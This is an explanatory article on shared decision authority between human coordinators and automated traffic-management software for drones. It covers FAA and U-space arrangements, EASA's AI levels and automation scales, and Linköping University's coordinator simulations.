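# Shared authority between human coordinators and AI in drone traffic management

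## How drone traffic is managed and which people take part

Unmanned traffic management (UTM) is a collection of digital services that plan, authorise, monitor and separate drone flights, mostly without human controllers. Its main purpose is to let drones fly out of sight of the people responsible for them, known as flying beyond visual line of sight. Europe calls its version U-space. In the United States, UTM covers airspace up to 400 feet (about 120 metres) above the ground. NASA set out the need for such a system in 2015. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, ran live and simulated trials with companies in 2019 and 2020 and has since begun to accept commercial services.

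Software makes or proposes most traffic decisions in UTM, while people set its limits, supervise it and sometimes overrule it. Shared authority is the division of those decisions between people and software.

### One delivery flight

To fly a parcel across an American suburb, a company (the "operator" in aviation rules) registers the drone and equips it with remote identification, a Wi-Fi or Bluetooth broadcast that lets the authorities match a drone overhead to its owner. The operator also needs the FAA's permission to fly out of sight, which the FAA currently grants through waivers and exemptions from its existing rules. In U-space, a European operator also needs an authorisation for each flight.

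The operator then plans the route, either with its own software or by subscribing to a service supplier, a company that checks flight plans, warns of airspace changes and watches flights in progress. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Traffic Management (UTM) Implementation Plan* (2023) distinguishes these suppliers from supplemental data providers, which deliver weather, terrain and surveillance information, and from the FAA's own data services, which publish airspace boundaries and temporary restrictions. Several suppliers may serve the same suburb, and they exchange plans under a common technical standard, with no central computer running the traffic.

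Strategic deconfliction removes overlaps between flight plans before take-off. The supplier represents each planned flight as blocks of airspace with start and end times. Two plans conflict if any of their blocks overlap in both space and time. The supplier finds the plans it must compare through a shared directory called the discovery and synchronisation service. Jessen (2025), in *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios*, explains how the directory keeps suppliers consistent: every stored plan has a version number, and a supplier that has checked against outdated information must check again. If an overlap remains, the operator can change the route or departure time and resubmit the plan.

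This layer protects a drone only from others whose operators take part. Simulations that the FAA commissioned from Johns Hopkins University confirmed that the participation rate matters for preventing mid-air collisions. Yet in 2023, a company asking to fly drones out of sight did not necessarily have to show how it would avoid other drones. The trials also revealed that operators and suppliers measured altitude from different reference levels, so two flight plans that looked clear of each other might not have been.

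Once the drone is airborne, the supplier's software compares its actual track with the plan, which is called conformance monitoring. If the wind carries the drone out of its block, the software alerts the operator's staff, who are supposed to bring it back or file a new plan. In the second phase of the trials, some operators took up to two minutes to correct a flight after such an alert, according to the FAA, while most suppliers expected the correction within 30 seconds.

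Tactical deconfliction changes the paths of drones already in flight to keep them apart. For example, a supplier might predict that the drifting parcel drone will meet another one and propose a different route. The line between tactical and strategic deconfliction is not sharp, since the FAA counts some replanning during flight as strategic too. The difference is how much time remains before the drones would meet. The United States is further along with strategic deconfliction. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System Traffic Management (UTM)* describes the letters of acceptance that the agency has started to issue to suppliers, which cover strategic deconfliction.

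The last layer is detect and avoid, by which a drone or its operator senses nearby traffic and evades it. It mainly protects crewed aircraft, such as a low-flying rescue helicopter, and an operator needs some means of avoiding them whether or not it uses a supplier. An operator may put all the sensors and software on the drone, or it may buy surveillance data from a supplier and leave the decision to its own staff, its ground station or the drone. A supplier could also compute the evasive manoeuvre and send the drone a command to carry it out. Manoeuvres that look identical may therefore have been chosen by a person, the drone or an outside company's software.

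After landing, the operator closes the plan, which frees the airspace for others. Nobody speaks to an air traffic controller if the flight is uneventful. The supplier's log remains available to investigators.

### Why UTM does without controllers

In conventional air traffic control, human controllers watch the aircraft in their airspace, keep them a minimum distance apart and give instructions by voice to pilots who follow the same flight rules. UTM replaces most of this voice communication with messages between computers. Drone operators receive airspace constraints as data and manage their own flights within them, without instructions from a controller.

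Scale is the main reason for automating drone traffic management. The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM) Concepts and Engineering* (2022) concludes that the existing air traffic management system cannot grow cost-effectively to serve the expected number of drone flights. *Human Interactions with Uncrewed Air Traffic Management* (Janisch, 2026), a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, adds that human performance would limit how many drones could use the airspace if a person had to make each traffic decision.

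The United States had over 860,000 drone registrations in August 2024, according to the FAA's *Drone Integration BVLOS Concept of Operations* (2025), where BVLOS means "beyond visual line of sight". For Europe, Janisch cites an optimistic projection of 390,000 drones by 2035, almost eight times the worldwide fleet of commercial aircraft forecast for about the same date. Neither figure counts flights. But if only one in a hundred of those European drones were in the air at once, assigning one person to supervise each flight would take 3,900 people on shift, plus others to cover breaks.

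Drone traffic today is much lighter than the traffic forecast for the future. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) counts seven drone companies with air-carrier certificates under Part 135 of the agency's rules. UTM is designed for a volume of commercial flying that mostly doesn't exist yet, which is why little is known about how people supervise it.

Unlike an airliner, a small drone has a short battery life and often lacks certification to aviation standards. Its room to manoeuvre also depends on who is underneath, because a detour that is safe in the air may take it over a crowded street. European planners therefore rely heavily on segregation, which keeps drones and crewed aircraft in different volumes of airspace. Air traffic controllers mainly work on separation, which keeps individual aircraft apart within the same volume. As of 2023, the FAA had prescribed no minimum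 distances for strategic deconfliction between drones.

### Three human posts

People still have roles in drone traffic management even though controllers take no part in routine decisions. Discussions of who "oversees" drone traffic tend to treat three different jobs as one.

The tower controller is the most familiar of these people, and the role already exists. This person manages crewed aircraft arriving at and leaving an airport, and drones may be flying inside or next to the controlled airspace. European rules already allow air traffic control to temporarily change where drones may fly there. Even then, Janisch notes, the controller remains responsible for the crewed aircraft and the traffic system for the drones. American arrangements were less settled when the FAA wrote its 2023 plan. Drone operators had few ways to interact with air traffic control, and the agency had not yet established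 when a supplier should notify a controller about a drone in trouble.

People in the industry largely agree that the tower should play a small part. In *Managing risk in controlled airspace*, published by CANSO, the trade association of air navigation providers, Andres Van Swalm argues that routine drone work would add to controllers' already heavy workload and so increase risk. He wants controllers involved only in exceptional cases, such as when a drone endangers a crewed aircraft. Van Swalm runs Unifly, which sells UTM systems, so he has a commercial interest in that division of labour, though it matches the general reasoning behind UTM.

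Drone operators already employ fleet staff, who look after only their own company's drones. Under Part 107, the American rule for routine small-drone flights, each flight has a remote pilot in command who has passed a knowledge test and is responsible for flying safely. The FAA has proposed a new rule for larger operations, Part 108, which would move much of that responsibility from the individual to the company. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety and security of the whole operation. Flight coordinators would be more directly involved in flying, but only where the aircraft's design requires it, because the FAA expects that many of these drones won't need a pilot's constant attention.

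Autonomy Global's *White Paper Part 108 NPRM* (2025), a summary of the proposal, gives the limit for one flight coordinator as the number of drones that person can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions. Emergencies are the harder test, since a change in the weather can make twenty drones that needed no attention all need it at once. Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* adds that the FAA would assess plans to fly several drones case by case.

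These posts are still proposals. Under a companion rule, Part 146, the FAA would certify the automated data services the flights rely on, including those of UTM suppliers. The FAA published the package in August 2025. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the final version went to White House regulatory reviewers on 10 July 2026 and that the agency has until 7 December to issue it.

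The coordinator who matters most for shared authority oversees all the drone traffic in an area, whichever companies operate the drones. A flight coordinator does not have this role, despite the similar name. The American architecture has no area-wide coordinator. The FAA publishes constraints, suppliers exchange plans, and each operator manages its own flights. U-space, as Janisch describes it, has no such coordinator either. Service providers guide the drones, and air traffic control can move the boundary between drones and crewed aircraft.

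In Janisch's three rounds of simulation, air traffic controllers managed crewed aircraft while also supervising automated drone traffic around an airport. Concerns about their performance led Janisch to suggest that a separate manager handle the airspace boundary. This would be the closest role to an area coordinator, though narrower than overseeing every drone above a city. Because there are no established area coordinators to study, researchers have to rely on simulations and on fleet staff and conventional controllers, whose tasks are only partly similar.

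### Rules, optimisation and machine learning

The automated part of UTM, the traffic system, is often called AI. Much of it is ordinary software that applies rules its engineers wrote out in full, such as "reject a plan if it overlaps an accepted one". Optimisation software searches possible routes and departure times for the combination with, say, the least total delay and no overlapping plans. Engineers choose both the quantity to minimise and the conditions the plans must meet. A machine-learning system instead derives its behaviour from data or from repeated trials in simulation, and its engineers may be unable to identify the rule behind a particular decision.

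Jessen's study, from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, tested the limits of the simplest kind in a simulated network with two suppliers and a plain overlap check, but no negotiation or automatic rerouting. A new airspace restriction forced 40 planned flights to replan at about the same time. Meanwhile, a drone already in the air had drifted off its plan and had 60 seconds to get a new one accepted before it had to declare a contingency. When the 40 requests arrived within 30 seconds, the slowest checks took nearly 30 seconds, half of the airborne drone's allowance. The checks were slow because whichever supplier finished first changed the shared picture of the airspace, and the other had to restart its check, up to five times.

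In the same simulation, one supplier's flight was rejected every time under normal conditions. When Jessen slowed the other supplier's connection to the directory, that flight began to be accepted, although its route had not changed. The two suppliers' flights did not conflict directly but were linked through other flights. A coordinator looking at the rejected flight on a map would not have seen why it was rejected. This was a single scenario in a simulated network, so little can be inferred from its timings about any real city. The mechanism is more general, and it is a reason not to assume that a person can always predict a traffic system just because its rules are simple.

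Machine learning is used less in drone traffic management than the talk of AI suggests. The FAA has started to use AI to process applications for Part 107 waivers and plans to use it for safety analysis, but it does not specify the technique. Neither use involves directing drones in flight. Van Swalm discusses using AI to spot anomalies, detect and resolve conflicts, and set priorities between flights, but he proposes introducing it step by step and is not describing systems already in service. He would first require thorough validation, human oversight, and software that can explain its decisions to the people supervising it.

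## What authority is and how it can be shared

"Human oversight" of a traffic system can mean that a person approves every route change, cancels some or only watches. These arrangements differ in who holds authority, which is easy to confuse with ability, control and responsibility.

Authority is the right to make a decision and have it carried out. Ability is having what the decision requires, including information, skill, working equipment and enough time. Control means actually influencing what happens, usually by repeatedly observing the situation, choosing an action, carrying it out and checking the result. Responsibility is the duty to secure an outcome and to answer for it, so it begins before a flight and may continue in court long afterwards.

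An imaginary flight shows how all four can belong to different parties. A drone carrying blood samples crosses a city under the control of its service supplier's software, which sends it route commands. An unmapped crane swings into its path. Only the drone has the ability to avoid the crane in time, because its camera has detected the arm and nobody on the ground has the picture. But the detour passes through airspace reserved for a helicopter, and only the coordinator has the authority to let a drone in. The company operating the drone is responsible for the flight, including any crash. If the coordinator needs ten seconds to approve the detour and the crane is five seconds away, the drone crashes even though nobody has broken a rule.

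Engineers working on highly automated cars have proposed that nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority, and that after an accident most of the responsibility should fall on whoever had most of the control. The flight above violates every part of this principle. One remedy would be to give the drone, which has the ability, some authority too, by letting it move up to 20 metres off its route without approval and leaving a margin of that width around the helicopter's airspace. The principle is a guide for designers rather than an experimental result, and it was not developed for drone traffic.

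The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses a narrower definition. Its Concept Paper Issue 02 (2024), which gives guidance on aviation systems that use machine learning, defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval. Under this definition, if a drone cannot change course until a coordinator clicks "accept", the coordinator holds authority over the change. If the software changes the course and reports it afterwards, the software holds authority, even if the coordinator can reverse the decision.

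The right to perform a task differs from the right to decide who performs it. A coordinator might be allowed to resolve any conflict by hand but not to switch off automatic resolution. Similarly, software might be able to propose that the coordinator take over a conflict but not to force the handover.

### Sharing, trading, consent and exception

People and software share control when both act on one function at once. A driver and a lane-keeping system share control of the steering when both apply force to the wheel. In drone traffic, a coordinator might sketch a detour while the software continuously adjusts it to keep clear of other drones. People and software trade control when it passes from one to the other. For example, the software resolves conflicts until the coordinator takes one over, and control of that conflict later returns to the software.

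Under EASA's scheme, a human and an AI system can share a goal, but each task belongs to only one of them at a time, although it may change hands. In its example, a pilot and an AI system jointly manage an aircraft's flight profile. The system handles speed, while the pilot handles attitude and trim and leaves the throttles alone. Other researchers use the terms differently, and Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues (2019), in *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear*, tried to unify the competing definitions of shared, traded and supervisory control.

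Trading authority can fail at the handover. If the coordinator believes the software is resolving a conflict, but the software is set to leave it to the coordinator, nobody resolves it. If both try to resolve it, the drone may receive incompatible instructions. Engineers in HAVEit, a European project on highly automated cars, dealt with this by letting the automation withdraw only after sensors confirmed that the driver had taken over, for example by steering or pressing a pedal. If the driver did not respond, the car brought itself to a safe stop. A drone traffic system could similarly keep responsibility for a conflict until the coordinator accepts it, but stopping safely is harder in the air. A drone with rotors can hover until its battery runs low, while one that depends on fixed wings for lift cannot stop in midair.

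Sharing and trading describe who acts, but designers must also choose what happens when the human does nothing. Under management by consent, the system acts only after the human approves, while under management by exception, it acts unless the human intervenes. Either default can be unsafe if the coordinator is distracted. Two converging drones may collide while the system waits for approval, or the system may cause a collision by automatically rerouting a drone based on a faulty position report.

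*A Framework for Dynamic Architecture and Functional Allocations for Increasing Airspace Autonomy*, by the NASA researchers Sakakeeny, Idris and colleagues, places consent and exception on neighbouring levels of a five-level scale. They developed the framework for large remotely piloted aircraft, such as cargo planes, with a few pilots looking after many aircraft. In their analysis, who should keep the aircraft apart depends on how soon they would come too close, how many aircraft each pilot has and whether the radio link still works. If the link fails, the pilot can no longer send commands, so the aircraft has to fly safely by itself, whatever authority the pilot formally holds. The paper illustrates this method of dividing up the work with an example but does not test how well pilots do it.

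### Ten levels and four stages

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known scale of automation in 1978, in a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. In simplified wording, its ten levels are:

1. The computer offers no help, and the human decides and acts alone.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options down to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
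5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. The computer gives the human a limited time to veto the action, then carries it out.
7. The computer acts and always informs the human afterwards.
8. The computer acts and informs the human only if asked.
9. The computer acts and informs the human only if its program calls for it.
10. The computer decides everything and acts without regard to the human.

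Consent is level 5 on the scale, and exception begins at level 6. The scale suits a single decision, such as whether to send one drone on a detour, but is less suited to the work that comes before the decision. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens addressed this in 2000 by dividing a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree.

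When two drones are converging, software might collect their positions, predict that they will pass 15 metres apart and offer several detours. The coordinator picks one, and the software sends it to the drones. On a rough 1-to-10 scale, the automation might score 9 for acquiring information, 9 for analysis, 2 for decision and 8 for action, an average of 7. If the scores for analysis and decision were swapped, the coordinator would work out which drones are in danger and the software would choose the manoeuvre. The average would still be 7, but the coordinator would have lost authority over where the drones go.

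A traffic system also has many functions besides resolving conflicts, such as approving flight plans, watching geofences and checking whether drones are keeping to their routes. Each function may have its own division of labour. *A Framework for Assessment of Autonomy Challenges in Air Traffic Management*, by Idris, Dao and colleagues, adds a dimension that Sheridan and Verplank's scale leaves out, the locus of control. A central body may perform a function alone, perform it with input from others, delegate it while keeping some rules and oversight, or have no part in it. The American network of suppliers and a single city-wide computer could be equally automated, but a coordinator would deal with several companies' systems in the network and only one system in the city.

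Idris and colleagues use four levels of automation and four of centralisation, which makes 16 combinations for each function. If each of the four stages could have any of these combinations, a single function could have 65,536 arrangements. Most would be useless, but the number gives an idea of how much a company leaves out when it describes its whole traffic system as "level 7".

### EASA's levels from 1A to 3B

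EASA nevertheless assigns one level to each AI-based system, mainly to determine how much evidence a developer must provide. The table below gives the levels in Issue 02. The drone examples are illustrations, except the one at 3A, which comes from EASA.

| Level | What the AI may do | Authority the human keeps | Example in drone traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Help to acquire and analyse information | Full | Software predicts which drones the wind will push off their routes |
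| 1B, human assistance | Help to make a decision | Full | Software lists two detours and the coordinator chooses one |
| 2A, cooperation | Carry out actions automatically, with the human directing the decisions | Full | The coordinator chooses a detour and the software sends it to the drone |
| 2B, collaboration | Make some decisions and carry them out under supervision | Partial | Software reroutes parcel drones, and takes over medical flights when the coordinator is busy |
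| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decide and act, with the human able to override when safety or security requires it | Limited, upon alerting | One person supervises a fleet and ends a drone's flight after an alert |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decide and act with nobody supervising | None (EASA writes "not applicable") | Software reroutes every drone and nobody can step in |

Issue 02 assigns levels only to systems that contain machine learning. The plain overlap check in Jessen's simulation, which rejected flight plans without human approval, would have no level. A coordinator could therefore have less authority over an unclassified program than over a neighbouring AI system at Level 2B.

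The level is also fixed. EASA classifies a system by the most it can do, even if it only offers advice on quiet days and makes its own decisions only in heavy traffic. The level therefore does not indicate who is deciding at a given moment. EASA acknowledges this and contrasts its levels with automation scales on which a system can move up and down during operation.

EASA's level 2A includes both systems that wait for the human's consent and systems that proceed unless the human intervenes. For example, it covers an assistant that configures an aircraft for landing after the pilot has decided on it, and a system that decides to continue an automatic landing unless the pilot chooses to go around. EASA counts the human as having full authority in both cases because the pilot can monitor and override everything the system does. Full authority therefore does not require the human to make every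 decision in advance.

#### Whose authority is partial

In Issue 02, "partial authority" describes what the human keeps. "Partial" appears in the classification table under "Authority of the end user", and EASA's definition of supervised automation confirms this reading. The paper's introduction is confusing because it describes all of Level 2, both 2A and 2B, as involving a "partial release of authority" to the system, whereas in the table the human keeps full authority at 2A. The detailed rules are clearer than the introduction. In them, the boundary is at 2B, where the AI takes over some of the authority to make decisions.

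EASA uses the term less carefully elsewhere. On its web page for Issue 02, EASA (2024) refers to an advance in the "authority level of AI-based systems", meaning the AI's share. The unsigned blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) quotes the proposed Issue 03 as calling Level 2 a "progressive release of partial authority", where "partial" would also describe what the AI receives. Readers of European documents therefore have to check whose authority the term refers to.

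Partial authority at 2B is still extensive, because EASA requires that at both 2A and 2B the human can intervene in every decision or action of the system. Unlike at 2A, the human at 2B cannot check every decision beforehand. In drone traffic, "partial authority" is more useful as a broad term for any arrangement in which the human decides, or can override, only some functions or situations and the traffic system decides the rest. A coordinator who can overrule the system's detours but not its geofence responses has partial authority in this sense. If the same AI system handles both, EASA's rules would put it above Level 2, and at those higher levels the human has at most "limited" authority.

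#### Cooperation and collaboration

At 2A, the AI helps the human achieve the human's goal. Tasks are divided in advance, the human gives directions and the system reports what it has done. The two don't need a common picture of the situation. At 2B, the human and the AI pursue a shared goal and can change their strategy and division of tasks as they go. That requires two-way communication and what EASA calls "shared situation awareness", although EASA adds that an AI system has only a representation of the situation and no awareness of it.

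EASA defines the difference more exactly by separating the allocation scheme, which is all the tasks the AI could ever receive, from the allocation pattern, which is the tasks it has now. The scheme is fixed at both levels, but the pattern is predefined at 2A and changes during operation at 2B. If software always handles conflicts between parcel drones and a coordinator always handles those involving police drones, the arrangement is cooperation, however sophisticated the software is. It becomes collaboration if the software can take on some police conflicts during a busy period and return them later, provided that police conflicts were in its scheme from the start.

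The right to reassign tasks matters more when the division of tasks can change during operation. If only the coordinator can reassign them, the coordinator can take back any decision but must manage the division of labour as well as the traffic. If the software can also reassign them, a coordinator may lose a task without having given it up. Both designs could qualify as 2B.

According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants humans to remain the sole decision-makers and warns against rules that might appear to grant AI operational authority. On EASA's scale, that position would permit Level 1 systems and those Level 2A systems that only carry out a human's decision. The association is talking about civil aviation in general, where a human usually flies one aircraft. A person who had to make every decision for hundreds of drones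 would face the same limits on human performance that led to UTM.

#### The proposed Issue 03

EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to Level 3, where the human may be at a distance or absent, and to more techniques, including reinforcement learning and systems that reason from a store of explicit knowledge. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also lists a new Level 0, for software that gathers and analyses information without interacting directly with a user or contributing to a decision. EASA warns in the same paper that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and asks for a workable role with training, alerts, and means of override and recovery.

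*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes two kinds of oversight that the proposal would allow at Level 3. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, a separate technical system monitors instead of a person. If that account is right, a traffic system could meet EASA's standard for oversight without anyone following the flights. Fully autonomous AI would remain outside the scheme. In the 2024 slides *EASA Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, placed it at a possible "Level 3C or 4", with a question mark, as future work if EU law turned out to permit it. Soudain also listed support for managing U-space among the uses of AI in aviation, so the agency has considered drone traffic.

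### Three hard cases

Suppose the software announces a detour and sends it to the drone after five seconds unless the coordinator vetoes it. This is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Its EASA level depends on whether the coordinator can still override the detour after the five seconds are up. Level 2 requires that the human be able to override the system's actions at any time, so the system can be at Level 2 only if the coordinator can still recall the drone after it has turned. Otherwise it is at Level 3. Of the two Level 2 categories, 2B fits better, because 2A requires that the human can cross-check every decision, and five seconds is very little time for that.

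Having a veto does not guarantee that the coordinator can use it. Someone who needs eight seconds to understand the map has authority without ability if the veto window closes sooner, and four simultaneous announcements leave little more than a second for each. EASA defines the human's position by what the human can do, so a veto window too short for anyone to use arguably shouldn't count towards Level 2. Designers may still keep such a veto. HAVEit's cars could take over by themselves in an emergency too sudden for the driver to handle, but the driver could still override them. The engineers knew that this gave the driver more authority than ability, and accepted it because the law required that a driver could always override the automation.

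An override that the system can refuse is harder to classify. Suppose a coordinator orders a drone back to its original route and the software rejects the order because another drone is now there. If the coordinator can insist by confirming the order, the refusal is only a warning and the coordinator keeps authority. If the refusal is final, the order was only a request. A final refusal rules out Level 2, where the human can intervene in everything. It also fits poorly with 3A, which assumes that the human can override the system when safety requires it, and with 3B, which assumes that no human is present. Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* reported that under an earlier version of the scheme, the test for 3B was that nobody could override the system. A final refusal would have met that test. Issue 02 provisionally separates 3A from 3B only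 by whether a human is present, so a coordinator who is present but cannot override the system falls between them.

Whether a refused order shows a transfer of authority also depends on the reason for the refusal. If a drone does not carry out an order because its radio has failed or its battery cannot take it that far, the coordinator lacks the ability to move it, but no authority has been transferred. When the drone's software forbids the route, however, an earlier decision by whoever wrote that rule overrides the coordinator's order.

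A city official might set the minimum distance between drones, give ambulance deliveries priority and ban flights over schools, but leave every individual decision to the software and have no way to intervene in a flight. Idris and colleagues would call this delegated control, since the centre keeps rules and some oversight while others do the work. On EASA's scale it is level 3B if nobody else supervises the flights, because the official takes no part in the operation. Careful rule-making cannot move the system down the scale, because EASA does not treat work done in advance as a substitute for supervision. Aviation Week quotes Soudain as saying that full oversight of the design phase is mandatory at every level, including 3B.

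Yet the official may determine where more drones fly than any coordinator does. This power comes closer to authority over individual flights when a rule can cover a smaller area and take effect faster. A ban that needs a month's notice cannot stop a drone that is heading for a school today. If the official can close a block of airspace 50 metres wide within two seconds, closing the block in front of that drone is in effect an instruction to a single flight. This is a clumsy way to direct one drone, because the closure also applies to every other drone that was going to pass through.

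## The coordinator and the digital assistant

Nobody yet works as an area-wide drone coordinator, but researchers at Linköping University in Sweden have been designing tools for the role. They work with air traffic controllers and LFV, the Swedish air navigation provider, and have built a simulator of drone traffic over a city. HAIKU, a European project on AI assistants in aviation, later used their simulator.

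Lundberg, Arvola and Palmerius (2021), in *Human Autonomy in Future Drone Traffic*, start from the limit that a human controller can manage about 7 to 15 conventional aircraft at once. These aircraft move slowly across the screen because the distances are long. Drones over a city would cross it much faster and could produce many conflicts quickly. If software has to handle the drones' individual movements, designers must choose which other decisions to leave to a person.

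### Six kinds of decision

Automation scales such as EASA's mainly describe how much the AI does. The Joint Control Framework (Lundberg and Johansson, 2020) also describes the kind of thinking involved. It sorts that thinking into six Levels of Autonomy in Cognitive Control (LACC), from why something is done at the top to how it is done at the bottom. The examples below involve two companies whose delivery routes cross.

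| Level | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 6, frames | What kind of situation is this? | A conflict between two companies, or a noise problem for residents |
| 5, effect goals | What should the intervention achieve? | Fewer conflicts between drones |
| 4, values | How much is enough, and which goal gives way? | The number of conflicts that justifies stepping in |
| 3, generic plans | Which reusable plan fits? | Give each company its own altitude |
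| 2, implementation | How does the plan apply here? | Move company A's drones up by 20 metres |
| 1, physical | Where are things, and what does each one do? | A drone climbs |

A higher number here does not mean more automation. A person or a machine can do the thinking at any of the six levels.

The framework also tracks the work over time using a chart called a Score. Researchers mark each perception, decision and action as a dot, with time on the horizontal axis and the six levels on the vertical axis. The chart can show, for example, that a coordinator spent ten minutes adjusting boundaries without reconsidering what the problem was. It simplifies the work, since the dots don't show how long anything took or how hard a decision was.

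### The Computer in Brussels

The Linköping team began with a workshop for four people, three of whom worked with air traffic control. The participants kept referring to "the Computer in Brussels", meaning a central automated system that controllers obey but cannot influence. The researchers identified 19 problem situations in the discussion, including football matches, police operations and solar flares. They then wrote scenarios for a future system and named the main one after the computer.

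The central character is Sam, an imaginary air traffic controller who works as a drone coordinator in a Swedish city. At the start of the day, the automation runs without her input. A delivery truck releases 15 drones in one district, and the system closes the area to all other drones. One drone has to wait outside, so the system assigns it a landing spot before its battery runs out.

Sam steps in when she hears on the radio that an ambulance helicopter is approaching the hospital. She sets up a temporary geofence, a virtual boundary in the airspace, to keep drones away from the landing. Because drone traffic is heavy, she also routes the lower layer of traffic clockwise and the upper layer anticlockwise so that drones flow smoothly around the hospital.

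By late afternoon people are home from work and want their parcels. Drones from two neighbouring delivery hubs keep crossing paths and having to avoid each other, which uses extra energy and makes deliveries less predictable. Sam reserves the airspace above each hub for the company that owns it. The two companies' drones still conflict elsewhere, so she assigns them to different altitudes. She prepares next for an evening football match. She considers giving the television company's drones the bottom layer and everyone else the top one, but decides on a geofence around the stadium that only the television drones may enter.

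Sam chooses a plan, such as a geofence or separate altitudes, and fits it to the place, which is work at levels 3 and 2. She never steers a drone; the drone companies' systems work out new routes and fly them. The simulator reproduces this division of labour by making the simulated delivery services renegotiate their flight plans each time the coordinator changes the airspace.

Sam's position at the upper levels is less clear. When Lundberg and colleagues describe the system's architecture, they make the regional controller responsible for the limits on risk, congestion and noise. Later they write that controllers lack full autonomy at levels 4 to 6 because rules and regulations govern them. The two passages are compatible if Sam sets limits within a range that regulators and the city have already fixed.

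In a second workshop, the researchers read the scenario to five people with a background in air traffic control. The discussion showed that nobody had settled how to decide which drones get priority, or who should decide it. Yet when the system in the scenario automatically closes the district, it gives the delivery truck priority. Somebody would have to write that rule, and it would bind Sam without her taking part. The participants also doubted that a coordinator would always have time to react to something like the helicopter. They concluded that when there isn't time, the task must be automated or delegated.

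#### A timed episode

The researchers then recorded the delivery-hub problem in their simulator. They moved it earlier, after the city had approved the two services but before any drone had taken off, because in the original scenario the companies were already in conflict when Sam acted.

Sixteen seconds into the recording, the operator notices that the two services' routes cross and suspects a conflict between companies. The suspicion grows because their plans use the same altitudes. The operator starts both services in the simulation and fast-forwards until traffic is fully developed. The software marks predicted conflicts on the map with crosses. After 1 minute 33 seconds, the operator decides that there are enough possible conflicts above the hubs to justify intervening, and soon adds a geofence around each hub. After fast-forwarding again, the operator sees that the drones still conflict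 between the hubs. The operator changes one service's altitude, checks that this has caused no new conflicts and accepts the result after 3 minutes 23 seconds.

Four times, the operator assesses the situation, acts, checks the effect and reconsiders. The actions are all at levels 2 and 3, but the decisions to act come from higher levels, where the operator redefines the problem and judges how many conflicts are too many. If software took over those higher levels, a person might still place geofences without deciding their purpose.

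The time of 3 minutes 23 seconds is weak evidence of how fast a real coordinator would be, because the researchers had played the scenario and its variations several times and it contained only two services. The recording does show that this kind of work suits planning better than emergencies. The operator could fast-forward the traffic three times to test an idea, which isn't possible with an ambulance helicopter on final approach.

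#### Freedom without steering

Lundberg and colleagues define human autonomy as the freedom to reason without constraints from authority and preconceptions. They argue that a coordinator can gain autonomy by giving up control of individual drones. Someone who steers drones one by one has no time to plan ahead or question their first impression. The researchers therefore gave Sam no control at level 1.

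Their conclusion holds if software takes over the steering and the coordinator gets to set goals and rules, but not if regulators and software designers have already fixed the goals and the coordinator can only choose between two geofences. Freedom to reason also doesn't imply authority, since a coordinator may have plenty of time to think about noise but no right to limit it.

Earlier design decisions can restrict a coordinator too. One controller in the second workshop pointed out that the ambulance helicopter might land somewhere other than the hospital. The researchers had designed their system around free flight, in which drones choose their own routes outside restricted areas, so the natural solutions were a fixed or a moving geofence. A system built around a grid of corridors would have made it easy to think of a dedicated corridor for the helicopter. As *Human Autonomy in Future Drone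 Traffic* explains, a coordinator who sees the need for a corridor cannot create one if the software does not support corridors.

A display can narrow a coordinator's thinking in the same way. The simulator marked conflicts between drones with conspicuous crosses but did not show noise or crowds on the ground. A coordinator busy removing crosses may never ask whether the drones should be flying over a crowd. Simplifying the map would make conflicts quicker to resolve but other problems harder to notice.

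The researchers favour planning before take-off because acting earlier gives the coordinator more options. However, the controllers in the workshop observed that regular air traffic is never exactly on time, so somebody always needs to revise even a good plan.

More freedom for the coordinator can mean less for others. When Sam assigns two companies to different altitudes, both lose some choice over how they fly. The paper concludes that designing autonomous systems is "inherently a question of power".

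These arguments come from scenarios, two small workshops and a simulation that the researchers rate as medium in realism. The workshop participants found the situations realistic, but the team did not test the design in the field or measure whether controllers reasoned more freely with it.

### Crossing the two scales

HAIKU's researchers combined the six levels with levels of automation (LOA) in a matrix called LACC-LOA, because the six levels alone do not show how far each kind of thinking has been automated. Lundberg explains the need for the matrix by comparing a system that can adapt to new situations with one that can only keep a vehicle in its lane. Both might run without human help, but they take over very different kinds of thinking.

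Suppose an ambulance helicopter is two minutes from landing at a hospital when the pilot radios that the patient is at a school and the helicopter will land on the school's playing field instead. Forty drones are nearby. The matrix below shows one possible division of the work, with EASA's levels as the columns. The incident and the entries are invented.

| Kind of thinking | Coordinator alone | AI informs or advises (1A, 1B) | AI acts, and the coordinator can always intervene (2A, 2B) | AI acts, with limited human intervention or none (3A, 3B) |
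|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, frames | Recognises an emergency landing away from the hospital | | | |
| 5, effect goals | Puts the helicopter ahead of all deliveries | | | |
| 4, values | | Estimates the delays from a small and a large closure; the coordinator picks the large one | | |
| 3, generic plans | | Suggests a fixed or a moving geofence; the coordinator picks the fixed one | | |
| 2, implementation | | | Places the geofence and reroutes the drones; the coordinator can change both | |
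| 1, physical | | | | Each drone turns and avoids its neighbours; nobody can steer it from the control room |

If one AI system did all the automated work, EASA would classify it as Level 3. That label would not show that a person decides what the emergency is and who has priority.

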